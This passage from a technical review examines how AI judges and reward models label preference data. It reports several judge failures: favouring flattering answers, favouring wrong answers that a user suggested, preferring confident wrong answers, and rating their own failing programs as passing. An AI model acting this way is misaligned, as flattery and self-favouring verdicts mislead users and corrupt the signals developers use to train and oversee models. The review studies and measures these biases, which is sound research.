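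This is far more than the 10% typical in the OpenAI experiment. One plausible reason is that OpenAI started from models trained only to predict text, while the newer student models had already received instruction or preference training. They may have learned much of what people like before they were trained on any weak labels.

In five of the 12 cases, the student was more accurate than the ceiling model. The largest lead was about 1.5 points, with Llama on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. That test had 1,222 pairs, so chance alone could move each model's score by a little over a point. Two differences in the labels could also have helped the student. Its teacher gave probabilities, such as 70% for one answer, while the gold labels recorded only which answer won. The teacher had also been trained on the original labels for the other half of the data, so its labels contained information about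 pairs the student never saw. A lead due to chance or this extra information would not contradict the ceiling claim.

Changing the dataset reduced accuracy much more than changing the labels did. Students tested on another dataset in the same category were on average 6.4 points less accurate than a model trained on that dataset's own labels. A model trained on the original dataset's gold labels was 5.2 points behind, so the weak labels accounted for only 1.2 points. Even if gold labels set the limit on one dataset, a model trained on them can do poorly on another: the Llama model trained on HelpSteer3's gold labels scored 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, compared with 72.6% for the one trained on Anthropic's.

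Both experiments differ from RLAIF in that the labeller was a small trained reward model. In RLAIF, developers usually pick a judge at least as capable as the model being trained, so the judge's errors are less likely to come from a lack of ability. A reward model could learn a large judge's consistent bias towards a certain style more easily than a small model's inconsistent errors. The share of the gap recovered in these experiments therefore doesn't predict the share that a prompted judge would recover.

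### When human labels beat the true score

Results from games and simulated robots challenge the idea that ground-truth labels set a ceiling. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained a reward model on people's choices between short clips of an agent's behaviour. The method worked on Atari games and simulated locomotion with human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. The performance of human labels relative to labels computed from the true reward varied by task.

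A correct score can still be a poor training signal when it ignores partial progress. In a driving game that awards a point only for overtaking, one clip might show the car closing in on the car ahead, while another shows it sitting still against a wall. Neither clip earns a point, so they correctly tie on score. A person would also be right to prefer the first clip, because it could lead to an overtake after the clip ends. A reward model that learns this preference will encourage the agent to get close enough to overtake.

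In other cases, people label for a goal that a game's built-in score doesn't measure, so the score sets no limit on the behaviour they can teach. Christiano and colleagues also taught agents complex new behaviours this way, with about an hour of human time.

#### A comparison on the same clips

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues at Apple (2024) compared human labels with labels computed from the task's own reward function in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* They used a simulated walking robot with three tasks: stand, walk and run. Fifty people compared each pair of clips, and the majority choice became the human label.

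In the first round, the robot had only explored without a goal, so both labellers judged the same clips. The crowd couldn't label 27 of the 200 pairs, and the researchers dropped those from both sets. They trained a reward model on each set of labels and a policy on each reward model for 20,000 steps. They measured each policy's true reward as a fraction of what a policy trained directly on the true reward earned. The policies trained from human labels scored higher on all three tasks, with 0.66 against 0.54 for standing, 0.87 against 0.69 for walking and 1.01 against 0.96 for running.

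This result appears to violate the ceiling, since the pairs were the same and the computed labels were correct by definition. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that ties explain it. When two clips looked about equally good, the crowd could say so, and the training label became 50% for each. The computed labels never contained a tie. If one clip earned 10.01 points and the other 10.00, the first was labeled better with the same certainty as if the scores had been 10 and 1.

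Training on a tie keeps the reward gap between two clips near zero, while training on a certain winner keeps widening it. Early clips show mostly aimless movement, so many of the computed winners may have won by a trivial amount. The crowd's labels were less accurate about which clip was better but carried information about how much the difference mattered, which violates the condition that both kinds of label be equally informative.

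A follow-up experiment gives this explanation some support. When the researchers kept only the 100 pairs on which people agreed most, the policy did worse at standing (0.55 against 0.66) and walking (0.56 against 0.87) than with 100 random pairs, though slightly better at running. Pairs without a clear winner therefore seem to be useful for training the reward model. But the 100 pairs with the least agreement gave the worst policies on all three tasks, so a reward model needs clear winners too. A more direct test would add ties to the computed labels whenever the two scores are close.

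The evidence for the human advantage is also fairly thin. The researchers averaged ten runs for each condition. The first-round differences were between 0.05 and 0.18, while policy scores had standard deviations of 0.12 to 0.28 over the first 190,000 steps of the full experiment. The test also measured policies after brief training, not whether the reward models ordered new pairs correctly.

The crowd agreed with the computed labels on 75% of walking pairs and 58% of running pairs. The 42% disagreement on running pairs is not an error rate, because the computed labels had no ties, so every tie from the crowd counted as a disagreement, even where the clips were nearly equal.

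After ten rounds of labelling, the result reversed. From step 190,000 onwards, policies trained on human labels scored 0.61 for standing, 0.80 for walking and 0.53 for running, compared with 0.96, 0.91 and 0.60 for those trained on computed labels. The crowd apparently had trouble choosing between attempts that were all fairly good. These scores are consistent with the ceiling claim but don't test it, because each policy produced its own clips after the first round, so the two labellers no longer judged the same pairs.

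The walking task also shows how narrow a computed score can be, because a high score didn't guarantee that the robot was walking. The policy trained on human labels ran instead, with both feet off the ground at once, and could still earn most of the available reward.

#### How much is the strength of a preference worth?

If near-ties explain the robot result, recording the strength of each preference should also help a language reward model. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, tested this at NVIDIA with 6,766 training pairs. Annotators marked the better answer as slightly better, better or much better, which gives a strength m of 1, 2 or 3. The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on the same pairs with three losses, where d is the reward gap between the chosen and rejected answers:

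- direction only: −log σ(d)
- margin: −log σ(d − m)
- scaled: −m log σ(d)

The margin loss requires a wider gap between the rewards of the two responses when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss has the same effect as repeating a pair m times, where m is larger for stronger preferences. On RewardBench, the reward model trained only on which response was preferred scored 91.5, as did the one trained with the margin loss, while the one trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7. When the reward model was first trained to predict helpfulness ratings, the scores rose to 92.7 for direction only, 93.0 for the margin loss and 93.7 for the scaled loss.

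Recording the strength of each preference therefore added between 0 and 1.2 points, depending on how the loss used it. All the labels came from humans, so the experiment doesn't show how many mistakes a judge could make before its finer grades stopped compensating for them. It does suggest that the extra information gives a modest advantage on a test that measures only which answer is better. Ties may have helped more in the robot experiment because so many of its early clips were almost equally bad.

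### Better results from pairs of weak answers

Another result seems to show that good training data doesn't need good answers. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) experiments with Tülu 3, an openly published training recipe for language models. The recipe's preference data include high-quality chosen answers produced with a strong model's help. The researchers replaced these data with pairs in which even the chosen answer came from a weak model with about 3 billion parameters. After DPO training on the new pairs, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model scored 0.4 points higher on average across benchmarks than with the original data.

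Tülu improved even on tasks where it was already better than the model that wrote the chosen answers. Its score on the GSM8K maths problems rose by 5.5 points when the chosen answers came from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which is worse at GSM8K than Tülu. Simply imitating those answers would have helped it little.

The hypothesis is that the model learns from the difference in quality between the two answers. This fits the Bradley–Terry loss, which depends only on the gap between two rewards. Two wrong answers to the coat problem can form a useful pair if one correctly applies the second percentage to the reduced price but then makes an addition error, while the other assumes that the two changes cancel out. A checker that tests only the final price rejects both answers, so it produces no pair.

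None of this counts against the ceiling claim, because the weak answers and the original Tülu answers form different pairs. The researchers also didn't train a separate reward model. The quality of the answers in a pair doesn't determine whether its label is correct. Testing whether correct labels limit what a model can learn from weak pairs would require relabeling those same pairs.

### Which comparisons changed only the labels

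The table sorts the experiments by what they held fixed. It includes two earlier RLAIF experiments that used a prompted judge.

| Comparison | Labels compared | Same pairs? | Same starting model? | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | People and a prompted judge | Yes | Yes | Agreement with people, and human ratings of policies |
| Yang and colleagues, relabelling test | Labels fixed by the prompts and a prompted judge | Yes | Yes | GPT-4's preference between policies |
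| Burns and colleagues | People and a small model | Same dataset | Yes | Agreement with people |
| Le and colleagues | Each dataset's own labels and a small reward model | Same dataset | Yes | Agreement with each dataset's labels |
| Metcalf and colleagues, first round | True reward and people | Yes | Yes | True reward earned by the policy |
| Metcalf and colleagues, later rounds | True reward and people | No | Yes | True reward earned by the policy |
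| Wang, Bukharin and colleagues | Human labels with and without strength | Yes | Yes, with different losses | Accuracy on RewardBench |
| *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* | Two different preference datasets | No | Yes | Average benchmark score of the policy |

Yang and colleagues came closest to comparing a prompted judge with ground truth on identical pairs. But their judge was a LLaMA model from 2023, the labels determined by the prompts were often unreliable, and the test measured policies rather than reward models. No experiment in the table labels the same pairs with both a current judge and an answer checker, then measures the accuracy of the two resulting reward models.

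PPE already contains most of what such an experiment needs. A researcher could have a current AI judge label pairs of PPE's checked answers, train one copy of a reward model on those labels and another on the ground-truth labels, and test both on questions that neither was trained on. The judge should also answer each training question itself. If the pattern in *No Free Labels* still holds, the two sets of labels will differ mainly on questions the judge answers incorrectly, and the experiment would show whether the reward model learns the judge's labeling mistakes or averages them out.

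## How position, length and style biases enter the reward model

A reward model tends to learn a judge's mistakes when their cause appears in its input, and to average them out otherwise. It typically scores each answer on its own, as *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) points out, so its input doesn't show which answer the judge read first. The input does include the answer's length, formatting and tone, as well as the prompt and any opinion in it that the answer might echo. A judge's preference for any of these can become part of the reward.

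### Answer order

To test for order bias, researchers show a judge every pair in both orders. An unbiased judge picks the first-placed answer half the time. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran this test on 21 judges with pairs from MT-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) was off by 0.4 percentage points and GPT-5.4 (March 2026) by 8.3. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from 2025, was off by 19.2 points, so it chose one of the two positions about 69% of the time. It also gave the most repeatable verdicts, so running it again would not have revealed the bias.

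The size of the bias depends on the material as well as the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points off on MT-Bench. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested the same model on news summaries and found 908 pairs where its verdict changed when the order was swapped. It chose whichever summary came second in both orders for 794 of these pairs, and whichever came first for one. The summaries may have been closer in quality than the MT-Bench answers. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* cites earlier work which found that order bias is strongest when the quality gap is small.

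If the developer shuffles the order of the answers, position bias becomes random error. Suppose the judge adds 2 units to the score of the first answer, and the better answer leads by 0.5 in quality. With Bradley–Terry probabilities, the judge picks the better answer 92% of the time when it comes first and 18% of the time when it comes second. The average is 55%, compared with 62% for an unbiased judge. The reward model therefore needs about five times as many labels, but the majority still favours the better answer. This holds for any bonus and any quality gap.

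If the order of the answers isn't shuffled, the judge's position bias becomes a systematic error. For example, if a pipeline always puts the newer model's answer second and the judge favours the second answer, the labels will favour whatever is typical of the newer model's writing, and the reward model can learn to reward those traits.

### Length and formatting

Shuffling the order of answers does not remove a preference for length, because a long answer is just as long in either position. Isolating that preference requires changing the length without changing the content. For *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had a language model expand 50 answers to nearly three times their length without adding facts. Other pairs presented the same content once in markdown, with features such as headings and bullet points, and once in plain prose.

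Each score below is the share of pairs on which the judge chose the longer or the formatted version, minus the share on which it chose the other version. A judge with no preference would score 0.

| Judge | Released | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
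| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | −0.04 | +0.10 |

The two negative scores could be due to chance, since there were only 50 length pairs. The judges' choices also depended on more than word count. When Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, every judge chose the complete version in at least 88% of pairs.

Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between a judge's verdict and the difference in length for all 21 judges, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This seems to contradict the results above, but their pairs were ordinary answers, which differ in much besides length. A judge could favour the longer of two equally good answers and still reject many long answers for their faults, and the two tendencies would partly cancel in a correlation. Norman and colleagues warn against concluding that the bias has disappeared,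 since they used a single judging prompt.

Reward models show why the two kinds of test can give different results. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on school maths problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a padded correct answer of about 480 words. An older model, based on DeBERTa, was close to chance when choosing between the wrong answer and the correct one of similar length, but often chose the padded answer over the wrong one. Several newer models were instead more likely to prefer the wrong answer once the correct one was padded. One of these, an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, still tended to give longer answers higher rewards on a general benchmark (rank correlation 0.27), presumably because the longer answers there were often better.

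A length bias in either direction is a systematic error. Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data that developers curated to remove the preference for long answers.

Formatting works the same way, and most judges in the table preferred it much more strongly than they preferred length. Soumik also asked two people to compare 30 of the formatting pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it in 73–97% of the same pairs. The fifth, GPT-4o, was close to the human rate at 53%. Two annotators are too few to settle what readers want, but the gap is large for most judges.

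### Confident tone and agreement with the user

Fein and colleagues tested for a bias towards confident tone by comparing "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in otherwise identical answers. All five reward models significantly preferred the direct version when both answers were wrong, and accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when only the correct answer expressed doubt. A reward model with this bias penalises a policy for admitting doubt even when the doubt is justified.

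Length and tone are also linked. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama policy against a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for every 100 tokens. The answers became shorter, but they also became more confident and less accurate on factual questions. Neither change appeared without the penalty. They suggest that style features are correlated, so when a policy can no longer gain reward from one, training shifts it toward another.

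To test whether a reward model favors answers that agree with the user, researchers put the user's view in the prompt. Fein and colleagues first selected questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The suggested answer outscored the correct one on 24% to 63% of these questions, depending on the reward model. The selection matters because there is some reason to favor the user's suggestion when the reward model can't identify the correct answer on its own. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) likewise measures judges' bias only on pairs they originally judged correctly.

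*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured judges' preference for flattery by having a model rewrite answers to flatter a user who had expressed an opinion. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The prompt and answer together show whether the answer flatters the user, so this error is also systematic.

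### From the labels to the reward model

Bharadwaj and colleagues studied both four reward models and the labels used to train them. The models were built on Gemma and Llama, and all four were trained on the same Skywork collection of preference pairs. The study examined five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each one to exaggerate the feature. They then had that version rewritten back to normal and compared the two rewrites, so that both would carry traces of rewriting. Three people judged each pair.

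In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer used a list, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the rewritten pairs, the reward models chose against the human majority in more than half of the jargon pairs but in only about 15% of the list pairs, because people liked the lists too. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people.

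So a 54.4% preference for jargon in the labels seems to have become a strong preference in the reward model. Part of the increase comes from the test, which records which answer scores higher and ignores the margin. If jargon were the only difference between the answers, a 54.4% label rate would correspond to a reward gap of log(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18. A reward model that had learned exactly this gap would choose the jargon version in every rewritten pair, but the gap would not change its choice in a pair where the plain answer leads by 2 in quality.

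An experiment gives better evidence that the labels cause the bias. When the researchers added training pairs in which the rejected answer contained the exaggerated feature, the reward model's disagreement with people fell by 17 percentage points for jargon and 23 for vagueness.

The study tested the three judges separately and didn't trace how any one judge's labels affect a reward model. We therefore can't tell from its figures how much of GPT-4o's bias toward flattering answers, for example, would carry over to a reward model trained on its verdicts. The study also treats the Skywork labels as human preferences, although the collection includes OffsetBias, a dataset that *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* describes as built from deliberately flawed answers.

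### Contradictory verdicts

Order bias can produce a cycle of contradictory verdicts. If a judge always picks the first answer and sees the pairs as A–B, B–C and C–A, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

*Taming the Judge* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a conflict detection rate for these cases. A judge compares every pair of answers to a prompt, and the rate is the share of prompts whose verdicts contain at least one cycle. On RewardBench 2, which has four answers per prompt and so six comparisons, the rate averaged 4.9% across judges and reached 6.7% for Qwen3-32B. A judge that tossed a coin for each comparison would produce a cycle on 62.5% of prompts. Larger sets of answers offer more chances for a cycle, so rates from sets of different sizes aren't comparable.

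A low conflict rate doesn't show that a judge is accurate. A judge that always picks the longest answer never produces a cycle, because lengths have a fixed order. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest conflict rate in the study but poor accuracy. Among four judging prompts for Qwen3-32B, the least accurate (76.8%) had the lowest conflict rate (2.3%), while the most accurate (85.7%) had a rate of 6.7%.

In Bradley–Terry training, a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A has much the same effect as a tie. With one label for each of the three verdicts, the loss is lowest when A, B and C have equal rewards. The labels are wasted, but they don't bias the reward towards length or any other feature.

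Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained policies directly on the verdicts, without a reward model. Their method deletes the smallest set of verdicts that breaks every cycle, then scores each answer by its wins minus losses among the remaining verdicts. A Qwen3-14B policy trained this way scored 52.7 on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark graded here by GPT-4.1, compared with 51.4 when trained on plain win rates and 49.0 before training. In a separate comparison, leaving the cycles in gave 51.2, breaking them at random gave 51.6, and the full method gave 52.7.

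These gains are modest and may be partly luck, since each score is the highest from any point in two training runs. For a smaller policy, the gain on Arena-Hard was only 0.5 points, and the score on a writing benchmark fell slightly. Deleting cycles also doesn't remove systematic errors. If Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1 both favour a certain style, a policy that adopts it will score well whether or not the verdicts were consistent.

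### Why accuracy on checkable pairs can mislead

A fixed preference for style matters more when two answers are close in quality, and that is a serious problem for the transfer claim. If a judge adds 1 unit to the more polished answer, it will pick whichever answer then has the higher total. On a maths pair, the correct answer might lead by 2 units of quality, so the judge always picks it. Between two decent letters of condolence, the better one might lead by only 0.5, so the judge always picks the more polished one. If polish and quality are unrelated, it is right about the letters half the time.

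A less mechanical judge would follow Bradley–Terry probabilities. The table assumes that the better answer is the polished one in half of the pairs and the plain one in the other half. The last column is for a flexible reward model trained on unlimited labels from this judge.

| Lead in quality | Judge's accuracy when the better answer is polished | Judge's accuracy when the better answer is plain | Judge's overall accuracy | Overall accuracy of an unbiased judge | Accuracy its reward model approaches |
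|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 73% | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 38% | 60% | 62% | 50% |

The judge's accuracy falls from 84% on the maths pairs to 60% on the letters, but polish explains little of the fall, since an unbiased judge would drop from 88% to 62% because the letter pairs are closer. Polish bias does more harm to the reward model, which learns the judge's majority verdict for each kind of pair. That verdict is always correct on the maths pairs, but on the letters it always favours the polished one. A reward model trained on an unbiased judge's verdicts would approach 100% on both sets. A developer who tested only on maths would find a good judge and an excellent reward model, and would not see that the reward model was no better than chance on letters.

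The argument assumes that answers to open-ended prompts tend to be closer in quality, and that the judge can recognise quality on the checkable ones. The second assumption often fails on hard questions. Norman and colleagues tested their judges on JudgeBench, whose pairs have a correct answer, and on MT-Bench, where the labels are human opinions. Only seven of the 21 judges did better on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, excluding pairs that people called ties.

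Those seven include the strongest judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the labels on 96.4% of JudgeBench pairs and 84.9% of MT-Bench pairs, and Claude Opus 4.6 had almost the same scores. Llama 3.3 70B scored lower on JudgeBench (66.4%) than on MT-Bench (84.1%). Checkable pairs therefore don't always overstate accuracy, but they are more likely to for a judge that can solve the problems, which is the kind developers want to use. The strong judges' lower scores on MT-Bench don't prove a style bias, because people disagree about open-ended answers and no judge can match all of them.

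The weaker version of the transfer claim, that a better judge of maths is also a better judge of letters, also has limited support. JudgeBench scores ranged over about 32 percentage points and MT-Bench scores over about six. Ranked by Cohen's kappa, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 came 17th on MT-Bench and fifth on JudgeBench. The top two judges on JudgeBench, the checkable test, were also the top two on MT-Bench, but below them JudgeBench rank was a poor guide to MT-Bench rank.

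### When style is part of what users want

A defender of AI feedback can reply that favouring polish isn't always an error. People want answers they can read, and a list is sometimes the clearest way to give six instructions. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people favoured lists about as often as the reward models did. If a plain letter leads a polished one by 0.5 units in other respects, a judge that adds 1 unit for polish will pick the polished letter. That verdict is right if users value polish at 0.8 units and wrong if they value it at 0.2.

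This reply is right about style in general, but it doesn't justify any particular judge's preference. To find out how much of the bonus is bias, a researcher could plant faults of varying severity in the polished answers, then compare how serious a fault has to be before readers and the judge each switch to the plain version. If readers switch over a small fault and the judge doesn't, the difference is bias. Soumik's formatting pairs have identical content, so they measure only the preference for polish when no fault has been added.

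Rich formatting can sway people as well as AI judges, so readers' choices can be biased too. It would help to measure how well people do after using an answer. One group could read the polished explanation of the coat problem and another the plain one, both correct this time, and then each group could work out the price of a different coat. If the readers of the polished version did better, the bonus for polish would be justified. If they preferred it but did no better, the developer would have to decide whether being pleasant to read is worth rewarding for its own sake.

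Questions with known answers already provide a test of confident tone, because confidence is useful to a reader only if confident answers are more likely to be right. There is no such test for a letter of condolence, because much of its value lies in how it reads, and the recipient's considered opinion may be the only evidence of its quality.

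## When a judge favours its own answers

Self-preference is an AI judge's tendency to favour its own answer more than the answer's quality warrants. It is hard to measure because a strong model's answer is often the better one. Early studies of open-ended tasks could show that models chose their own answers, but not whether those answers were better. Pairs in which the better answer is known let researchers count how often a judge wrongly chooses its own. Most of those errors turned out to have little to do with who wrote the answer.

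### Recognition or familiarity

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) examines whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised 1,000 articles from each of two news datasets. Each model then compared its summaries with summaries by people and the other models. In one test it picked the better summary, and in another it tried to identify its own. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time.

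The quality test revealed self-preference without an answer key. Suppose GPT-4 assigns its own summaries a 70% chance of being better than GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 assigns its own a 50% chance of being better than GPT-4's. The true chances must add up to 100%, but these add up to 120%, so at least one model is overrating its own summaries. In the experiment, the total was above 100% for every pair of models.

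The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using examples from 500 articles. Both became more than 90% accurate, and the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it favoured them. Panickssery and colleagues caution that this correlation doesn't prove recognition causes the preference. They also told the judge who wrote each summary. When they swapped the names, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured the summary wrongly credited to them on one dataset, but the swap made no clear difference on the other. A judge that labels training pairs doesn't normally see these names.

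Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges simply favour familiar text. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which for an answer of n tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the i-th token. If every token has a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4, and more predictable text has a lower value. A model's own answers tend to have low perplexity because it writes by choosing tokens that it considers probable.

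The researchers used chatbot conversations on which people had voted. Four of the six open models they tested favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. When the difference in perplexity was the same, most of the six chose other models' answers about as often as their own. This suggests that the models favoured familiar text, whoever wrote it.

Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with people on 94.5% of the pairs where they preferred its answer, but on only 42.5% of the pairs where they preferred the other one. The researchers take the difference, 0.52, as the size of the bias. Human error probably accounts for some of it. GPT-4's answer lost only 278 of 2,238 votes, so if people mislabelled 5% of pairs at random, about 100 of those losses would be pairs where GPT-4's answer was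 better.

Overall, GPT-4 agreed with people on 88.0% of these pairs, but a judge that always chose GPT-4's answer would have agreed on 87.6%. A developer who saw only the 88.0% would not know that a judge could reach nearly the same agreement without comparing the answers.

Later evidence suggests that familiarity is at most part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a study of how judges compare answers in different languages, found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in log perplexity. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that self-preference was more closely related to self-recognition and answer length than to perplexity.

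### Votes that a model deserves

Chen, Wei and colleagues (*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, 2025) used maths problems, multiple-choice factual questions and programming tasks, all of which have checkable answers. Eleven judges from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models. When exactly one answer was correct, the researchers counted a judge's vote for its own answer as legitimate if that answer was correct and harmful if it was wrong.

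Stronger models voted for their own answers more often, and they were usually right to. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a maths problem, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures can be high because a strong model is rarely wrong. Suppose a judge's own answer is correct in 95 of 100 pairs, and it votes for itself in all 95 and in four of the other five. Then 95 of its 99 votes for itself are correct, but it misjudges four of the five pairs in which its own answer is wrong.

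If a reward model can recognise the pairs that the judge gets wrong, it will learn to get them wrong too. The judge's wrong votes may not come from favouritism, though. A judge that believes a 25% cut and a 25% rise cancel out will say that the coat still costs its original 80 pounds. When it compares answers, it will then prefer "80", even if another model wrote it. *No Free Labels* had already found that judges do much worse at judging answers to questions they can't answer themselves.

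### Comparing a judge's mistake with another model's

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, set out to separate favouritism from mistaken belief. They start with three quantities:

- Acc is the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer really is better.
- LSP, legitimate self-preference, is the average probability that the judge picks its own answer when that answer is better.
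- ILSP, illegitimate self-preference, is the same probability when its own answer is worse.

The judge's overall preference for itself is Acc × LSP + (1 − Acc) × ILSP. Subtracting Acc, the preference it deserves, gives

bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP).

Suppose Acc is 0.6, ILSP is 0.4 and LSP is 0.9. The judge wrongly votes for itself on 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 of all pairs and wrongly votes against itself on 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The bias is 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10.

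For a reward model, the sum of those two numbers matters as well as their difference, because a judge can look fairer while its labels get worse. The judge mislabels 0.16 + 0.06 = 22% of pairs. If LSP fell to 0.73, the bias would be almost zero, but the judge would mislabel 32% of pairs.

Guessing can also look like self-preference. A judge that chooses at random picks its own answer half the time, so its measured bias is 0.5 − Acc, where Acc is the share of pairs in which its own answer is the better one. If that share is 20%, the judge appears to favour itself by 30 percentage points.

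To correct for this, Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's losing answer with another model's answer that lost to the same opponent. In the coat example, the judge first compares its own "80" with a correct "75", then compares another model's "80" with the same "75". If it votes for its own answer 60% of the time and for the other model's 55%, only the five-point difference can be due to authorship.

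The table shows some of their results for MMLU, the set of factual questions.

| Judge | Vote for its own wrong answer | Vote for another model's wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 53.9% | 51.1% | 2.8 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 60.0% | 47.1% | 12.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 points |
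| Gemma 2 27B | 43.2% | 42.3% | 0.9 points |

Most of the apparent self-preference disappears, but a substantial part remains in the largest Qwen and Llama judges. The small judges mostly made mistakes they would also have made on answers that weren't their own.

The paper's headline figure, 89.6%, is the share of self-preference that the judge's uncertainty explains, according to the introduction. The abstract can be read to mean that this share survives the control, but the detailed results support the introduction. They show an average reduction of 89.6% across the 50 combinations of judge and task other than news summaries. In these combinations, judges gave their own losing answers 39% of the vote on average, about five percentage points more than they gave other models' losing answers. With the four news-summary combinations included, the difference remained statistically significant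 in 28 of 54.

On the news summaries, which come from a repeat of the experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured other models' losing summaries over their own by 18 to 23 points. But the summaries used as controls for GPT-4 came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3, and may have been better even though they lost, so this comparison doesn't show that GPT-4 is biased against itself.

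The same doubt applies to the other tasks, because two wrong answers needn't be equally wrong. A judge that believes the coat costs 80 pounds will prefer its own "80" to another model's "90", even if it ignores who wrote each answer. To address this, the researchers kept only controls that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and the results were similar but less precise.

Pombal and colleagues found a much larger effect in some newer judges. They asked 12 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether programs passed particular tests, then checked the verdicts by running the programs. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to approve its own failing programs as those of unrelated models. The ratio was 6.0 for gpt-oss-120b, which Liu and colleagues used as a gold judge, and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

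GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate even though its ratio was 20. A judge would get the same ratio by wrongly passing 10% of its own failing tests but only 0.5% of other models'. GPT-5 also writes better programs, so its remaining bugs are probably harder to find. When the researchers compared problems of similar difficulty, the ratio was between 7 and 15 for the three harder groups and zero for the easiest.

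This is good evidence that difficulty alone doesn't explain the effect. But GPT-5 may misread a problem in the same way when it writes the program and when it judges it. Roytburg and colleagues' control would help to distinguish this from a preference for its own answers, if enough other models make the same mistake.

### Whether reasoning helps

Chen, Wei and colleagues report that judges are less likely to choose their own wrong answers when they first write out a long chain of reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues describe their evidence as inconsistent and report that self-preference rose for the Qwen models and on MMLU.

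Their figures are somewhat more favourable to reasoning than their description suggests. With reasoning, four of the five judges voted more often for their own wrong MMLU answers than without it. But all five also voted more often for other models' wrong answers, and the gap between the two narrowed for every judge, from 12.8 points to 2.7 on average. Reasoning seems to have made the judges more likely to accept a wrong answer, whoever wrote it. On maths, the gap widened from 2.1 points to 8.5, with large increases for two of the Qwen models. These comparisons are rough because the sets of examples differed in size.

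The two papers also tested slightly different things. Chen, Wei and colleagues included models trained specifically to reason at length, while Roytburg and colleagues asked ordinary models to think step by step. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning effort did not reduce newer models' self-preference on instructions that a program can check. Reasoning may well improve a judge's labels, but developers can't rely on it to remove self-preference.

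### Self-preference on open-ended tasks

Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so researchers need a substitute. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the majority verdict of three other models as a "gold judge". It defined self-preference as the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the gold judge gives those same answers. The gold judge agreed with people on 74 of 100 pairs.

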